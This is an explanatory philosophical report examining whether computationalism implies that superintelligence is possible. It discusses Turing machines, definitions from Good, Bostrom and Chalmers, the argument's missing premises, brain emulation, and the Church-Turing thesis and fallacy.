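# Does Superintelligence Follow from Computationalism?

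## What do computationalism and superintelligence mean?

Computationalism is the view that thinking is a kind of computation, the same broad kind of process as in a calculator or a laptop. A superintelligence would be a system that greatly outperforms the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks that matter. People often combine the two ideas in a short argument: the brain is a computer, and computers keep improving, so computers will eventually outthink us.

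In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) gave a numerical version of the argument. He assumed that a brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, each with some 5,000 synapses (the junctions where one neuron signals to another), and that each synapse carries 100 signals a second at five bits per signal. He calculated that the brain performs roughly 10¹⁷ operations a second, while the fastest supercomputer in December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10¹². If processing speed kept doubling every 12 to 18 months, supercomputers would reach the brain's speed somewhere between 2015 and 2024. Bostrom did not think this calculation settled the matter, since a superintelligence also needs software, and he went on to discuss where that software might come from. The everyday argument usually considers only hardware. It also depends heavily on the words "computer" and "outthink", which both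 need careful definition.

### Computation and universal computers

In *Philosophy of AI*, the philosopher Vincent Müller notes that before about 1945 a "computer" was a person whose job was to do calculations by a fixed routine. Such a routine is an algorithm, a mechanical step-by-step procedure that leads to a result once someone completes it. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that could do this job. A Turing machine has an endless tape for memory, a head that reads and writes symbols on the tape, and a finite list of rules. It is an idealisation, with unlimited memory and time.

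A very small one will add one to a number in binary notation. The head starts at the rightmost digit and follows three rules:

- If the symbol is 1, write 0 and move one place left.
- If the symbol is 0, write 1 and stop.
- If the place is blank, write 1 and stop.

Suppose the tape holds 1011, which is eleven. The head changes the last 1 to 0 and moves left, changes the next 1 to 0 and moves left, then reads a 0, changes it to 1 and stops. The tape now holds 1100, which is twelve. The machine has carried the one as a schoolchild would, although nothing in it understands numbers. The same three rules work on a numeral of any length.

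This machine does only one job. Turing's crucial addition was a machine that reads its rules from the tape, along with the data. It looks up the rule that fits the current symbol, carries it out, and looks up the next. Swapping the 0s and 1s in the first two rules on the tape makes the same machine subtract 1, turning 1100 back into 1011. A universal computer is a machine of this sort that can compute whatever any Turing machine can, given the right program and enough memory and time. Laptops and phones are universal computers, within the limits of their memory. According to the Church-Turing thesis, a Turing machine can calculate whatever anyone can calculate by following a definite step-by-step method, so in that respect a universal computer is as general as a calculating device can be.

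The three rules for adding one do not specify a material. To take Müller's examples, engineers could carry them out with cogs and wheels, relays, DNA or quantum states, and the computation would be the same. The rules also do not determine what the symbols stand for. The string 1010110 can represent the number 86 or, in the standard code for text, the letter V. The adding machine turns it into 1010111, which can represent 87 or W.

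Some philosophers find this freedom of interpretation troubling. John Searle, the best-known critic of computational theories of mind, held that the electrical changes in a machine are really there, while the computation is "in the eye of the beholder". If he is right, when we call the brain a computer we are describing how we interpret it, which may reveal little about the brain itself. The objection matters a good deal to the theory of mind but less to the question of what machines can do, since a chess program's moves win or lose the game however we describe its circuits.

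### Varieties of computationalism

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science traces computationalism to Thomas Hobbes, who speculated in the seventeenth century that a suitably organised mechanism could perform the simple operations that thinking consists of. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts drew on Turing's notion of computation to propose that networks of neurons in the brain carry out the computations that make up mental activity.

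Current statements of computationalism differ in strength. Rescorla (2024), in *The Computational Theory of Mind*, describes it as the view that the mind is a computational system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The computational theory of mind* (2005) addresses the narrower doctrine that the mind is literally a digital computer, in a specific sense of "computer". Much depends on what "computation" covers. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind*, the loosest usage includes any information processing, while the strictest includes only digital computation of Turing's kind; some versions admit analog computation, which works with continuously varying quantities, or a mixture of the two. Theorists also disagree about how much of the mind's work is computational. Block and Rey (1998), in *Mind, computational theories of*, extend the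 notion well past arithmetic, to deduction, induction, decision making and inference to the most likely explanation.

Hardly anyone denies the loose reading, that brains process information, but it does not imply that a digital machine can do the same processing. On the strict reading, human thinking is the running of some algorithm. If so, a universal computer with enough memory and time can run it too. Müller makes this point with suitable caution, saying that if human intelligence is wholly due to computation, then it "appears possible" to recreate that computation on an artificial device.

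In this report, computationalism means the claim that cognition is a kind of computation. Here it is a claim about intelligent performance, such as proving theorems, planning journeys, holding conversations and designing bridges. It is easy to confuse with two other claims.

A weaker claim than computationalism is that computers can *model* minds. Meteorologists model the atmosphere on computers without supposing that the atmosphere is a computer, and a psychologist may likewise treat a program as a useful tool. Searle called this position "weak AI" and reserved "strong AI" for the claim that a suitably programmed computer really is a mind. He added that nobody expects a computer simulation of lactation or photosynthesis to produce milk or sugar. He may be right about minds, but the comparison is a poor one for performance, because a simulation can produce much of what intelligence produces.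 For example, if a simulated mathematician prints out a proof, other mathematicians can check it and use it. So a critic who denies that minds are computers, but grants that computers could model them closely enough to match their output, has granted most of what the argument for superintelligence requires from the theory of mind.

The other claim, which some researchers hold, is that computation is also enough for consciousness, the having of experiences. *Testing the Machine Consciousness Hypothesis* (Fitz, 2025) investigates the hypothesis that consciousness is a "substrate-free functional property" of certain computational systems, meaning that it depends on how a system works and not on what it is made of. One can accept computationalism about performance and reject this claim. Searle's most famous argument shows how different the two issues are. He imagined himself in a closed room,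 following a rule book that told him how to answer strings of Chinese characters with other strings. Readers outside would think a competent Chinese speaker had written the answers, although Searle understood none of the Chinese. He concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. But the thought experiment assumes that the answers are good, so it gives no reason to doubt that a program could produce them.

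Neural networks count as computation too. This can seem doubtful because early AI researchers wrote out symbols and rules by hand, while engineers now mostly train networks of simple units on large amounts of data, and nobody writes down the resulting rules. But each unit only multiplies its inputs by stored numbers, adds up the products and passes on a value that depends on the sum. Training adjusts the stored numbers by more arithmetic. Müller accordingly classes machine learning as a computational method, and a Turing machine could carry out every step of it, though very slowly. Someone who says that the brain is a neural network and therefore not a computer is using "computer" in a narrower sense than we use here.

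### Definitions of superintelligence

The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime code-breaking, gave the earliest of the standard definitions. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) calls a machine ultraintelligent if it can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good expected the first one to contain a vast artificial neural network. He was responding to B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a merely average artificial mind would be uneconomical, but he thought it fairly probable that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent machine at double the cost.

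Good's definition requires a machine to far surpass any person at "all" intellectual activities, so a system that outclassed everyone at mathematics, medicine and law but was mediocre at engineering would not qualify. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine is by definition a better designer of machines than any person. From this Good derived his "intelligence explosion", in which machines design better machines and leave human intelligence far behind.

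Bostrom's definitions are slightly less demanding. In 1998 he required an intellect that far surpasses the ablest people in "practically every field", including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skill. He left open whether it would be conscious and whether it would run on a digital computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue. He excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things that no individual can, they are not intellects and do worse than a single brain in many fields. For example, one cannot have a real-time conversation with the scientific community. Bostrom (2014) kept the main idea in *Superintelligence*, the book that brought the term to a wide public, where he defined it as an intellect whose cognitive performance far exceeds the human level in nearly every domain of interest. He also wrote there that superintelligences "greatly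 outperform the best current human minds across many very general cognitive domains". The computer scientist Yorick Wilks (2019), a critic of the book, explains that the definition must cover many domains because machines have long beaten people in narrow ones, from arithmetic to chess. Without that requirement, a pocket calculator could qualify.

David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, used a scale. By "AI" he meant an artificial system at least as intelligent as an average human, by "AI+" one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and by "AI++", or superintelligence, one far more intelligent than that. He suggested that an AI++ is at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. This requires much more than clearly outperforming the best human experts, and an argument that establishes AI+ may fall well short of establishing AI++. The scale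 also assumes that intelligence can be measured and compared across very different systems, which Chalmers acknowledged and treated as a simplifying assumption to revisit. He further assumed that speed is a separate matter, so running the same mind faster does not make it more intelligent.

The standard in Bostrom's definitions is the useful one for most purposes, so "superintelligence" here means a system that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive tasks that matter. All these definitions compare a system with humans, so a system could satisfy any of them and still make mistakes, fail to predict the weather a year ahead, or lose an argument. None of them requires God-like capability, the power to know, predict or achieve almost anything, which is a far stronger idea.

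### Judging intelligence by behaviour

For the purposes of the argument, Chalmers also proposed measuring intelligence wholly by behaviour and dispositions to behave, where behaviour means a system's physical outputs. The following discussion adopts this stipulation. The measure includes dispositions, meaning what the system would do with problems that nobody has yet given it, because past successes could be the result of luck or a store of prepared answers.

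Chalmers made the stipulation because critics such as Searle and Ned Block object that a system could match human behaviour and still lack consciousness or understanding, and he wanted the argument to go forward without settling that dispute. He himself believes that a system which duplicated our internal computational structure would also duplicate the important inner aspects of our minds. He thought the argument lost little by the stipulation, because systems with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were truly conscious or intelligent. A new drug, for example, would work equally well if its designer had no inner life. Readers who think that real intelligence requires understanding can substitute a phrase such as "superhuman performance" throughout without changing the questions about what machines could do.

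This is a broader standard than the Turing test, in which a human interrogator converses by teleprinter with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Müller thinks Turing very likely meant that passing the test is sufficient for intelligence but not necessary, since plenty of intelligent creatures cannot type. A superintelligence might well reveal that it is a machine by being too good. Müller also cites a definition that is more useful here, from the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

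### Possible, attainable and predicted

"Computers will outthink us" is a prediction. When pressed, someone defending it may retreat to the weaker claim that people *could* build such computers, or to the still weaker claim that physics doesn't rule them out. Something is physically possible if the laws of physics permit it with finite matter, energy and time, even if no one can build it. It is attainable if actual designers, human or machine, could build it in a realistic time. A crewed ship to another star is probably physically possible but not attainable at present. Anything people will in fact build must be attainable, and anything attainable must be physically possible, but the converses are false. Computationalism is a claim about what kind of process thinking is, so it bears most directly on physical possibility and provides no information about who could build such computers, with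 what budget or by when.

Bostrom made a similar distinction in 1998. He wrote that studies of physical feasibility can show at best what will happen given that people want it, and not when. Chalmers included the distinction in his conclusion that there will be AI++ "before too long, absent defeaters". By a defeater he meant anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create further intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a loss of interest or a deliberate ban. He did not count everything that might prevent superintelligence, because that would make the conclusion nearly trivial. If governments banned the research tomorrow and the ban held, forecasts of superintelligence would be wrong, but designers would be no less capable of building it than before.

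The record of forecasts illustrates the same point. Chalmers lists several: Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, the novelist Vernor Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in a 1996 essay that he later marked obsolete, expected a runaway growth of machine intelligence by 2021. Bostrom observed in 2014 that people had kept expecting human-level machines in about twenty years ever since the 1940s. He added that these failed predictions do not imply that AI is impossible or will never arrive. The pioneers had underestimated the technical difficulties, but their error did not show how large those difficulties were. Since neural networks began to succeed on a large scale in the 2010s, forecasters have mostly underestimated the pace of progress instead. Errors in both directions are evidence about how well people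 forecast technology, not about the physical limits on intelligence.

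## Does the possibility of superintelligence follow from computationalism alone?

Computationalism alone does not imply that superintelligence is possible. In a valid argument, the conclusion must be true whenever the premises are, so one coherent situation in which computationalism is true and superintelligence is impossible shows that the inference is invalid, however unlikely the situation is. Three imaginary worlds meet this condition, and each lacks something that the everyday argument depends on.

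### Three imaginary worlds

In the slow-machine world, human thinking is an algorithm that a universal computer can run given enough memory and time, but it runs fast only in living tissue. The best electronic version is a billion times slower than a brain, so it needs about 32 years for what a person does in a second, and nearly half a million years for a proof that takes a person an afternoon. Every other program that could do the same work is just as slow. Growing larger or faster brains doesn't help either, because the tissue overheats. All of this is consistent with computationalism, which is not a claim about speed. However, the machine premise, that an artificial device can run the computations behind human intelligence at a usable speed and cost, is false in this world.

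Kelly (2017), a technology writer, believes something similar about the actual world. He points out that all computers are equivalent only if we ignore time and memory, and concludes that very human-like thought requires very human-like tissue. He is right about time, but a difference in speed between two materials can favour either of them, and a pocket calculator multiplies far faster than people do. Kelly also expects silicon minds to exceed us in many respects while thinking quite differently, so the world he describes is much more favourable to machines than the slow-machine world. Biological computationalism, a recent position described by Research in Estonia (2026), sounds similar too. It holds that brains compute, but that their computation is inseparable from its physical realisation. However, its proponents are concerned with consciousness, and the same account allows that digital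 systems can become more capable.

Now suppose that machines run human-like minds cheaply and well, but that nothing can do much better than a human. Even if evolution had found the best design for a mind, engineers could still run that design much faster or run a million copies of it. So this "ceiling world" also requires that the laws of physics limit every mind to roughly the brain's speed, and that adding more minds to a problem soon stops helping. Such a world would have an endless supply of competent artificial workers but no superintelligence. The missing premise, headroom, is that human ability lies well below the highest level that logic and physics allow.

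Kelly asks of our own world, "Why can't we be at the maximum?" He takes the idea seriously because every other physical quantity seems to be finite, so intelligence should be finite too. Intelligence may well be finite, but that does not tell us where the limit lies. The speed of light, for example, is finite but about thirty million times the speed of a sprinter.

In the lost-program world there is headroom, and even a program that would greatly outperform every human while running on an ordinary laptop, but nobody ever finds it. Even a program of only 1,000 bits, about as long as a short text message, is one of roughly 10³⁰¹ possible strings of that length. A computer that had tested 10¹⁸ of them every second since the Big Bang would have covered about 4 × 10³⁵. Real designers improve what they have a little at a time instead of searching blindly, so we must also assume that in this world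 every small improvement on a human-level design leads to a dead end. Superintelligence is then physically possible, but nobody can build it. This world lacks the attainability premise, which says that designers can find and build one of the superior systems that are physically possible.

### The argument with its missing premises

Claims about ceilings and better programs make sense only if one mind can be clearly superior to another, so the argument needs this as a further premise. Some computationalists doubt it. Pinker, in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, endorses the computational theory of mind but thinks it nonsensical to ask when an AI will "exceed human-level intelligence". The repaired argument therefore has five premises and two conclusions. The brackets show which conclusion depends on each premise.

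1. Computationalism: human cognition is a kind of computation. (Physical possibility and attainability)
2. Machine premise: an artificial device can run the computations behind human intelligence at a usable speed and cost. (Physical possibility and attainability)
3. Comparison premise: there is a meaningful sense in which one mind can be clearly superior to another. (Physical possibility and attainability)
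4. Headroom premise: human ability lies well below the highest level that logic and physics allow. (Physical possibility and attainability)

Conclusion A: a superintelligent machine is physically possible.

5. Attainability premise: designers can find and build one of the superior systems that are physically possible. (Attainability only)

Conclusion B: superintelligence is attainable.

Conclusion A depends mostly on the headroom premise. If physics allows a level of ability far above ours, then something could reach it, whether or not thinking is computation. Computationalism and the machine premise give us reason to think a machine could. For the argument to be valid, the headroom premise must also be read as covering what machines can do, and across nearly all the tasks that matter, since outperforming us only at chess wouldn't make a machine superintelligent.

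Refuting one of the premises removes the argument's support for its conclusion but does not show that the conclusion is false. I ruled out improved brains in the slow-machine world by stipulation. In the actual world, as Chalmers notes, people might enhance brains genetically, surgically or with drugs, and a sufficiently enhanced brain could be a superintelligence even if electronic minds proved unworkable.

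Popular versions of the argument usually leave out some premises. In a TED talk, the writer Sam Harris said that anyone who doubts superintelligence must reject one of only three assumptions: intelligence is a matter of information processing in physical systems, we will keep improving our machines, and we are nowhere near the peak of intelligence. These correspond roughly to computationalism, attainability and headroom. Harris supported the machine premise only indirectly, by noting that some existing machines have narrow superhuman abilities and that brains are made of atoms. He took the comparison premise for granted when he placed a chicken, his listeners and the mathematician John von Neumann on a single spectrum.

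Harris's treatment of attainability is the weakest part of his argument. He said that the rate of progress doesn't matter, because any progress is enough. But if each year's improvement were half as large as the one before, progress would never stop, yet the total improvement would never exceed twice that of the first year. If superintelligence required more improvement than that, we would never reach it. Harris ended by saying that we are building "some sort of god", which goes beyond both conclusions A and B.

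In his 2016 talk *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*, the programmer Maciej Cegłowski set out a longer list of six premises for Bostrom's case before attacking it: minds exist, brains are ordinary matter, many kinds of mind are possible, computers can still become much faster, artificial minds would work on electronic time scales, and an AI would want to improve itself repeatedly. He needed the last two because his target was sudden, runaway growth in intelligence. A superintelligence that took engineers two hundred years to build and did not want to improve itself would still satisfy conclusion B.

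### Two routes to headroom

There are two different reasons to believe the headroom premise. One is that a mind much like ours could do far more with greater resources. Harris supposed that electronic circuits work about a million times faster than biochemical ones, and concluded that an artificial team no cleverer than the researchers at a good university would do 20,000 years of intellectual work in a week. The arithmetic is about right, but the factor of a million applies to the components, and a computer may need many component steps to do the work of one neuron.

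In his later reply to critics, Chalmers imagined a being that achieves in one second what the Manhattan Project achieved with hundreds of geniuses over five years. Five years is about 158 million seconds, so a copy of the project's staff would have to run 158 million times faster. Chalmers thought such a being would be at least as far above us as we are above a dog, even if nobody ever discovered a better way of thinking. The example works better for the project's calculations than for the whole project, since much of the work was building enormous plants to produce uranium and plutonium, which faster thinking could not have done in a second.

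This route requires more of the hardware than the machine premise does. A machine that was as fast as the brain and cost as much to run would satisfy the premise but provide little extra. The route also requires a mind that can use additional time. A mouse's brain running a million times faster would presumably not discover calculus. Human minds are more promising, because scientists often solve in decades what they could not solve in an afternoon, and large groups of them solve problems that individuals cannot.

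The other reason is that a better design may be possible. Cegłowski, who rejects the larger argument, illustrated this by comparing a cheetah with a motorcycle. The motorcycle is faster, though someone in pre-industrial times might have thought nothing could be, and evolution had no direct path to it. Chalmers argued similarly that the space of possible computations is vast and that it would be extremely surprising if evolution had come close to exhausting it.

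I find this plausible, but the size of the space is not enough by itself. Noughts and crosses has an enormous number of possible strategies, and none of them can beat a player who makes no mistakes. The argument also needs some reason to think that human thinking, unlike perfect play at noughts and crosses, can be improved on, and that reason has to come from evidence about human abilities. Chalmers admitted that he had no knockdown argument that AI++ is possible. Cegłowski thought that the best possible mind might be twice as smart as a person or sixty thousand times as smart, and that nobody knows how to find out which.

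Bostrom's book divides superintelligence in much the same way. According to the reading guide *Superintelligence 5*, a speed superintelligence does what a human does but faster, a collective superintelligence combines many smaller intellects, and a quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot. The first two rely on more resources, and the third on a better design. Either more resources or a better design would be enough for headroom if it went far enough. A better design might outperform us even if machines are no faster than brains, and faster hardware might do so even if evolution has already found the best design.

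### Chalmers's argument

The best-known philosophical argument for superintelligence has a different structure. Using his scale of AI (human level or better), AI+ (above any human) and AI++ (far above), Chalmers argued in three steps:

1. There will be AI, before long and absent defeaters.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+, soon after and absent defeaters.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++, soon after and absent defeaters.

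From what he calls the equivalence, extension and amplification premises, Chalmers concludes that, absent defeaters, there will be AI++ before too long. He uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades.

Computationalism is not one of these premises, and Chalmers says explicitly that the AI need not be a computational system. The equivalence premise covers the machine premise and much of attainability, because it implies that people can build a human-level machine. Extension and amplification cover headroom and the rest of attainability. He supports extension by arguing that designers will create AI by a method they can easily improve, and amplification by arguing that more intelligent systems are proportionately better at designing intelligent systems.

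Chalmers considers two obstacles that correspond to the ceiling world and the lost-program world. We might be at or near an upper limit of intelligence, or there might be higher levels that we are not clever enough to reach, which he calls a "failure of takeoff". He finds neither very plausible. Both obstacles matter only if machines reach human level in the first place, for which he offers two arguments.

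### The emulation argument

Chalmers's first argument is that we could copy the brain. The human brain is a machine, we will be able to emulate it before long, and if we emulate it, there will be AI. So there will be AI before long, unless something prevents it. By a machine, Chalmers means a complex system whose parts, and the interactions between them, are governed by laws. Biologists treat every other organ this way. Someone who believes that a nonphysical soul intervenes in the brain will reject the premise that the brain is a machine. Chalmers grants that the question isn't entirely settled, but he thinks the evidence is against such intervention.

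The step from emulation to AI is nearly true by definition, because he measures intelligence by behaviour. But it requires an emulation, not just an imitation. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may write convincing new entries, but if we ask it about a childhood memory that the diary omits, it will most likely make one up. An emulation would reproduce the brain's internal causal processes, so it would either have the memory or report that it didn't.

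The remaining claim is that we will be able to emulate a brain. Chalmers supports it partly by saying that we can simulate microphysical processes as closely as we like. This supports the claim less than it seems to, because it would be equally true in the slow-machine world, where a simulation accurate to the last atom might take 32 years to simulate one second. A usable emulation has to leave out most of the physical detail, and nobody yet knows how much it can leave out. The level of detail greatly affects how much computation is needed. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) reports that very simple models use about 1,000 operations a second to simulate one neuron, an electrically realistic model uses 1.2 million, and more detailed models use a thousand to ten thousand times as many as that.

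The field has made real progress since 2008, when Anders Sandberg and Bostrom published a roadmap for it. Zanichelli and colleagues report that researchers now have several complete wiring diagrams of the adult fruit fly's brain, and whole-brain models of the fly that reproduce known circuit dynamics. Mapping cost about $16,500 per neuron for the first animal nervous system mapped, that of a tiny worm, and about $100 per neuron in recent work on larval zebrafish. Even at $100 per neuron, mapping a brain of 10¹¹ neurons would cost ten trillion dollars, and mammalian neurons are harder to trace. Clusters of graphics processors have run simulations approaching the size of a human brain, although with greatly simplified neurons.

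Nobody has yet recorded every signal from more than 90 per cent of the neurons in any animal's brain at once, and nobody can reliably work out what a circuit does from its wiring alone. These are mostly shortages of data, which suggest that emulation will take a long time but give little reason to think it is physically impossible. In what he called seat-of-the-pants estimates, Chalmers allowed the rest of this century to simulate individual cells and their connections very well, another century for whatever internal structure remains, and a third century for the body and its environment.

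Even a perfect brain emulation would establish only the equivalence premise. An emulation of an average person would have average intelligence, and Chalmers acknowledges that, beyond a certain point, emulating brains more accurately does not produce more intelligent systems. To make the emulation more intelligent, designers would have to run it on faster hardware, run many copies together, or modify it.

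### The evolutionary argument

Chalmers's second argument is that evolution produced human-level intelligence, and if evolution could do it, so can we before long. Shulman and Bostrom quote an early version by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who compared intelligence with flight. Birds, bats and insects had shown that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before anyone built an aeroplane. Evolution works without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, ought to be faster.

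But we would find that intelligence had evolved on our planet however improbable that was. Shulman and Bostrom ask us to imagine that workable designs for intelligence are so rare that evolution finds one on only 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life. Every civilisation that evolved would still find that evolution had produced intelligence on its own planet. So our existence is much weaker evidence than it seems about how hard intelligence is to produce.

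One reply uses the self-indication assumption, a controversial principle for reasoning about one's own existence. It says we should favour hypotheses on which more observers exist, and there are far more observers if intelligence evolves easily. Critics object that this answers a biological question with almost no biological evidence. A less controversial reply appeals to intelligence that evolved separately from ours, for example in octopuses. Our existence did not require clever octopuses, so they are some evidence that at least the earlier stages of intelligence evolve fairly easily. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the evolutionary record should raise our confidence in human-level AI but is still consistent with intelligence being exceedingly hard to evolve.

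One could also try to repeat evolution on a computer. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that all living animals together have about 10²⁵ neurons. If simulating each neuron takes 1,000 operations a second, and a billion years of evolution must fit into one year, the computer must perform 10³⁷ operations a second. Their own range, for different levels of detail, is 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴, while the fastest supercomputer at the time managed 10¹⁶. At the rate of improvement they cite, a factor of ten every 6.7 years, supercomputers would need a century to reach even the bottom of that range. Engineers could greatly reduce the computation needed by selecting directly for intelligence and leaving out features such as immune systems. But Shulman and Bostrom could not tell whether this would reduce it by a factor of 10⁵, 10¹⁰ or 10²⁵, so it is hard to conclude anything about when repeating evolution would become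 feasible.

These problems affect attainability much more than physical possibility. Human intelligence has evolved once, which is enough to show that physics permits it, at least in living tissue, even if evolution was extremely lucky. In his reply, Chalmers accepted that the doubts were serious enough to make the evolutionary argument secondary and to rely mainly on emulation to support the equivalence premise. The premise does not depend on these two arguments alone. Chalmers also listed machine learning as a possible path, and engineers have made the most capable systems so far by training neural networks, not by copying brains or repeating evolution.

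### From "could" to "will"

To conclude that superintelligence will come, Chalmers needs to move from what people and machines can do to what they will do. He assumes that anyone with a capacity will use it if they are sufficiently motivated and circumstances are reasonably favourable. The possible defeaters are therefore lack of motivation and unfavourable circumstances, and he considers lack of motivation the more likely obstacle. He admits that the line between an unused capacity and a missing one is blurry. Suppose that emulating one brain would cost everything the world produces for a century. We could say that people are able to do it but lack the resources, which is a defeater, or that they are not able to do it, which makes his premise false.

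The prediction can therefore fail in many ways without affecting Conclusion A, which does not depend on a date or on machines designing successively better machines. If brain emulation takes two thousand years and no other method works sooner, there will not be AI "before long", but the delay will not make superintelligence any less physically possible. If machines somewhat better than us cannot design anything much better than themselves, the amplification premise is false, but a far superior system may still be physically possible and may still be achievable by another method.

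For this reason, the two claims can deserve very different degrees of confidence. Suppose someone gives the equivalence premise a probability of 90 per cent, extension 80 per cent if equivalence holds, and amplification 70 per cent if both hold. By Chalmers's argument, they should give superintelligence a probability of about 50 per cent, absent defeaters. They can consistently be almost certain that superintelligence is physically possible.

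## What does the Church-Turing thesis show about building minds?

The Church-Turing thesis contributes less to the case for the machine premise than many writers suppose. People who accept the premise often argue that a Turing machine can calculate anything calculable and that the brain is a kind of calculator, so a computer with the right program could do whatever a brain does. The thesis does support an argument of this kind, but Church and Turing made a claim about people who calculate by rule, not about brains or machines in general.

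### The original thesis

In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), the philosopher Jack Copeland explains that the thesis is about what logicians call effective methods. An effective method, such as long division, consists of a finite number of exact instructions and reaches its result in a finite number of steps. A person could in principle carry it out with only paper and pencil, and without any insight or ingenuity.

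Turing's version of the thesis, proposed in 1936, is that a Turing machine can calculate whatever a person can calculate by an effective method. The logician Alonzo Church independently proposed an equivalent thesis that year. Both men wanted to prove that no effective method can decide which formulas of a basic system of logic are provable, so they needed a precise account of what effective methods can do.

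Turing argued for the thesis from the limits of a human clerk, who can recognise only a finite number of symbols, can take in only so many squares of paper at once, and has only a finite number of relevant states of mind. The clerk's next step depends only on the symbols in view and the current state of mind. Turing answered the worry that a state of mind is richer than any machine setting by imagining a clerk who does one step at a sitting and leaves a note explaining how to go on. The note must contain whatever the state of mind contributes to the calculation, and a machine can follow notes too. The logician Kurt Gödel, who had found Church's proposal unsatisfactory, accepted the thesis after seeing Turing's analysis. Turing himself thought that all arguments for the thesis ultimately appeal to intuition, but most logicians and mathematicians believe it.

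There are well-defined problems that no Turing machine can solve. The best known is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever stop on a given input. Suppose a program H always did this correctly. Someone could then write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program would stop when given its own text. D then does the opposite, running forever if H answers yes and stopping if H answers no. Given its own text, D would stop if and only if it didn't stop, which is impossible, so H cannot exist. By the Church-Turing thesis, no clerk following rules can solve the halting problem either.

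### Two stronger claims

Many writers use the name "Church-Turing thesis" for one of two claims that go well beyond clerks:

- The physical Church-Turing thesis: whatever a physical system can compute, a Turing machine can compute.
- The simulation claim: a Turing machine can simulate any finite physical system as accurately as we like, whether or not that system is computing anything.

The claim that a computer can simulate any finite physical system would cover brains, which are finite physical systems, even if computationalism were false. The physicist David Deutsch and the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram each proposed something close to this claim in 1985.

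Both claims depend on the laws of physics. Ord's *Hypercomputation* illustrates this with a universe containing a rod whose length, written in binary, is an endless string of digits that no Turing machine can generate. People there can measure lengths with unlimited precision, so measuring the rod would be a physical process that no Turing machine could simulate. But clerks in that universe would do long division as ours do, so the original thesis would still be true.

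Copeland regards both claims as open questions about our universe. Robin Gandy, a student of Turing's, gave the best-known argument in favor. He proved that a Turing machine can calculate the behavior of any machine that works in separate steps without randomness, provided that its parts cannot be smaller than some minimum size and its signals cannot travel faster than some maximum speed. However, his proof does not apply to systems that vary continuously, and physicists normally describe nature with continuous quantities. As an argument against, Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards showed that a wave obeying a familiar equation can start in a computable state and later behave in a way that no Turing machine can simulate. Nobody knows whether the starting states they used are physically possible.

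### The Church-Turing fallacy

Copeland coined the term "Church-Turing fallacy" for the mistake of treating the original thesis as if it established one of these stronger claims about the mind. Someone who makes this mistake usually assumes that the mind is a mechanism, cites Church and Turing, and concludes that a Turing machine must be able to simulate the mind. In *The Broad Conception of Computation*, Copeland says that Turing never stated any such principle about the limits of machines, and that the belief that he did has badly misled cognitive scientists and philosophers.

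Even Searle, a critic of strong AI, wrote in 1992 that a digital computer could demonstrably simulate the brain, because by Church's thesis a computer can simulate anything that we can describe precisely enough as a set of steps. But the thesis applies only to steps that a clerk could follow, and Searle gave no reason to think that everything in the brain consists of such steps. Patricia and Paul Churchland wrote that a standard computer, with the right program and enough memory and time, can compute "any rule-governed input–output function". The halting problem is a counterexample. Its rule is definite (answer yes if the program stops, and no otherwise), but no standard computer can follow it in every case.

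In *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence, Part 2*, Kurzweil, an inventor known for predicting superhuman AI, makes a related mistake. He presents the thesis as the claim that human thought cannot solve any problem that a Turing machine cannot solve, but the thesis covers only thinking that requires no insight. Turing did not suppose all thinking is like this. In 1948 he called rule-following "discipline" and wrote that "discipline is certainly not enough in itself to produce intelligence". He called the missing ingredient "initiative" and hoped to copy that in machines too.

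A subtler version of the fallacy relies on the fact that Church, Turing and others defined computability in very different ways, yet their definitions picked out exactly the same functions. The AI pioneer Allen Newell took this agreement to show that they had found the most general kind of machine. Copeland replies that they were all analysing effective methods, so their agreement is good evidence about what a clerk can calculate but no evidence that machines are limited to the same functions.

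Müller (2011), in *On the Possibilities of Hypercomputing Supertasks*, disputes Copeland's history. He points out that Turing's 1936 paper calls a number computable if a machine can write down its decimal, and that Turing said in a 1947 lecture that "rule of thumb" processes and machine processes are the same. Copeland answers that Turing used "machine process" to mean a process that a Turing machine could carry out, as Turing explained in the same lecture. Copeland seems to be right, but the dispute matters little for superintelligence, because Turing's argument about the clerk would not support the stronger claims even if he believed them.

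### Are the brain's functions computable?

In *Computationalism, the Church–Turing Thesis, and the Church–Turing Fallacy*, Piccinini (2007) examined whether any version of the thesis could support computationalism. The original thesis implies only that if the brain follows an effective method, a Turing machine can compute the same results. The physical Church-Turing thesis implies only that if the brain computes, it computes nothing beyond the reach of a Turing machine. Neither helps determine whether the brain computes. Piccinini thinks that only research on neural mechanisms can show whether the brain is like a digital computer, which performs computations, or like a stomach, which does not.

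A claim about all physical systems would avoid this problem, but Piccinini has two objections to it. The boldest version, that Turing machines can compute everything physical systems do, is false if anything in nature is truly random, and it is hard to state for quantities that vary continuously. It would also be useless as a theory of the mind, because it would apply to stomachs and storms as much as to brains and so could not explain what is special about thinking.

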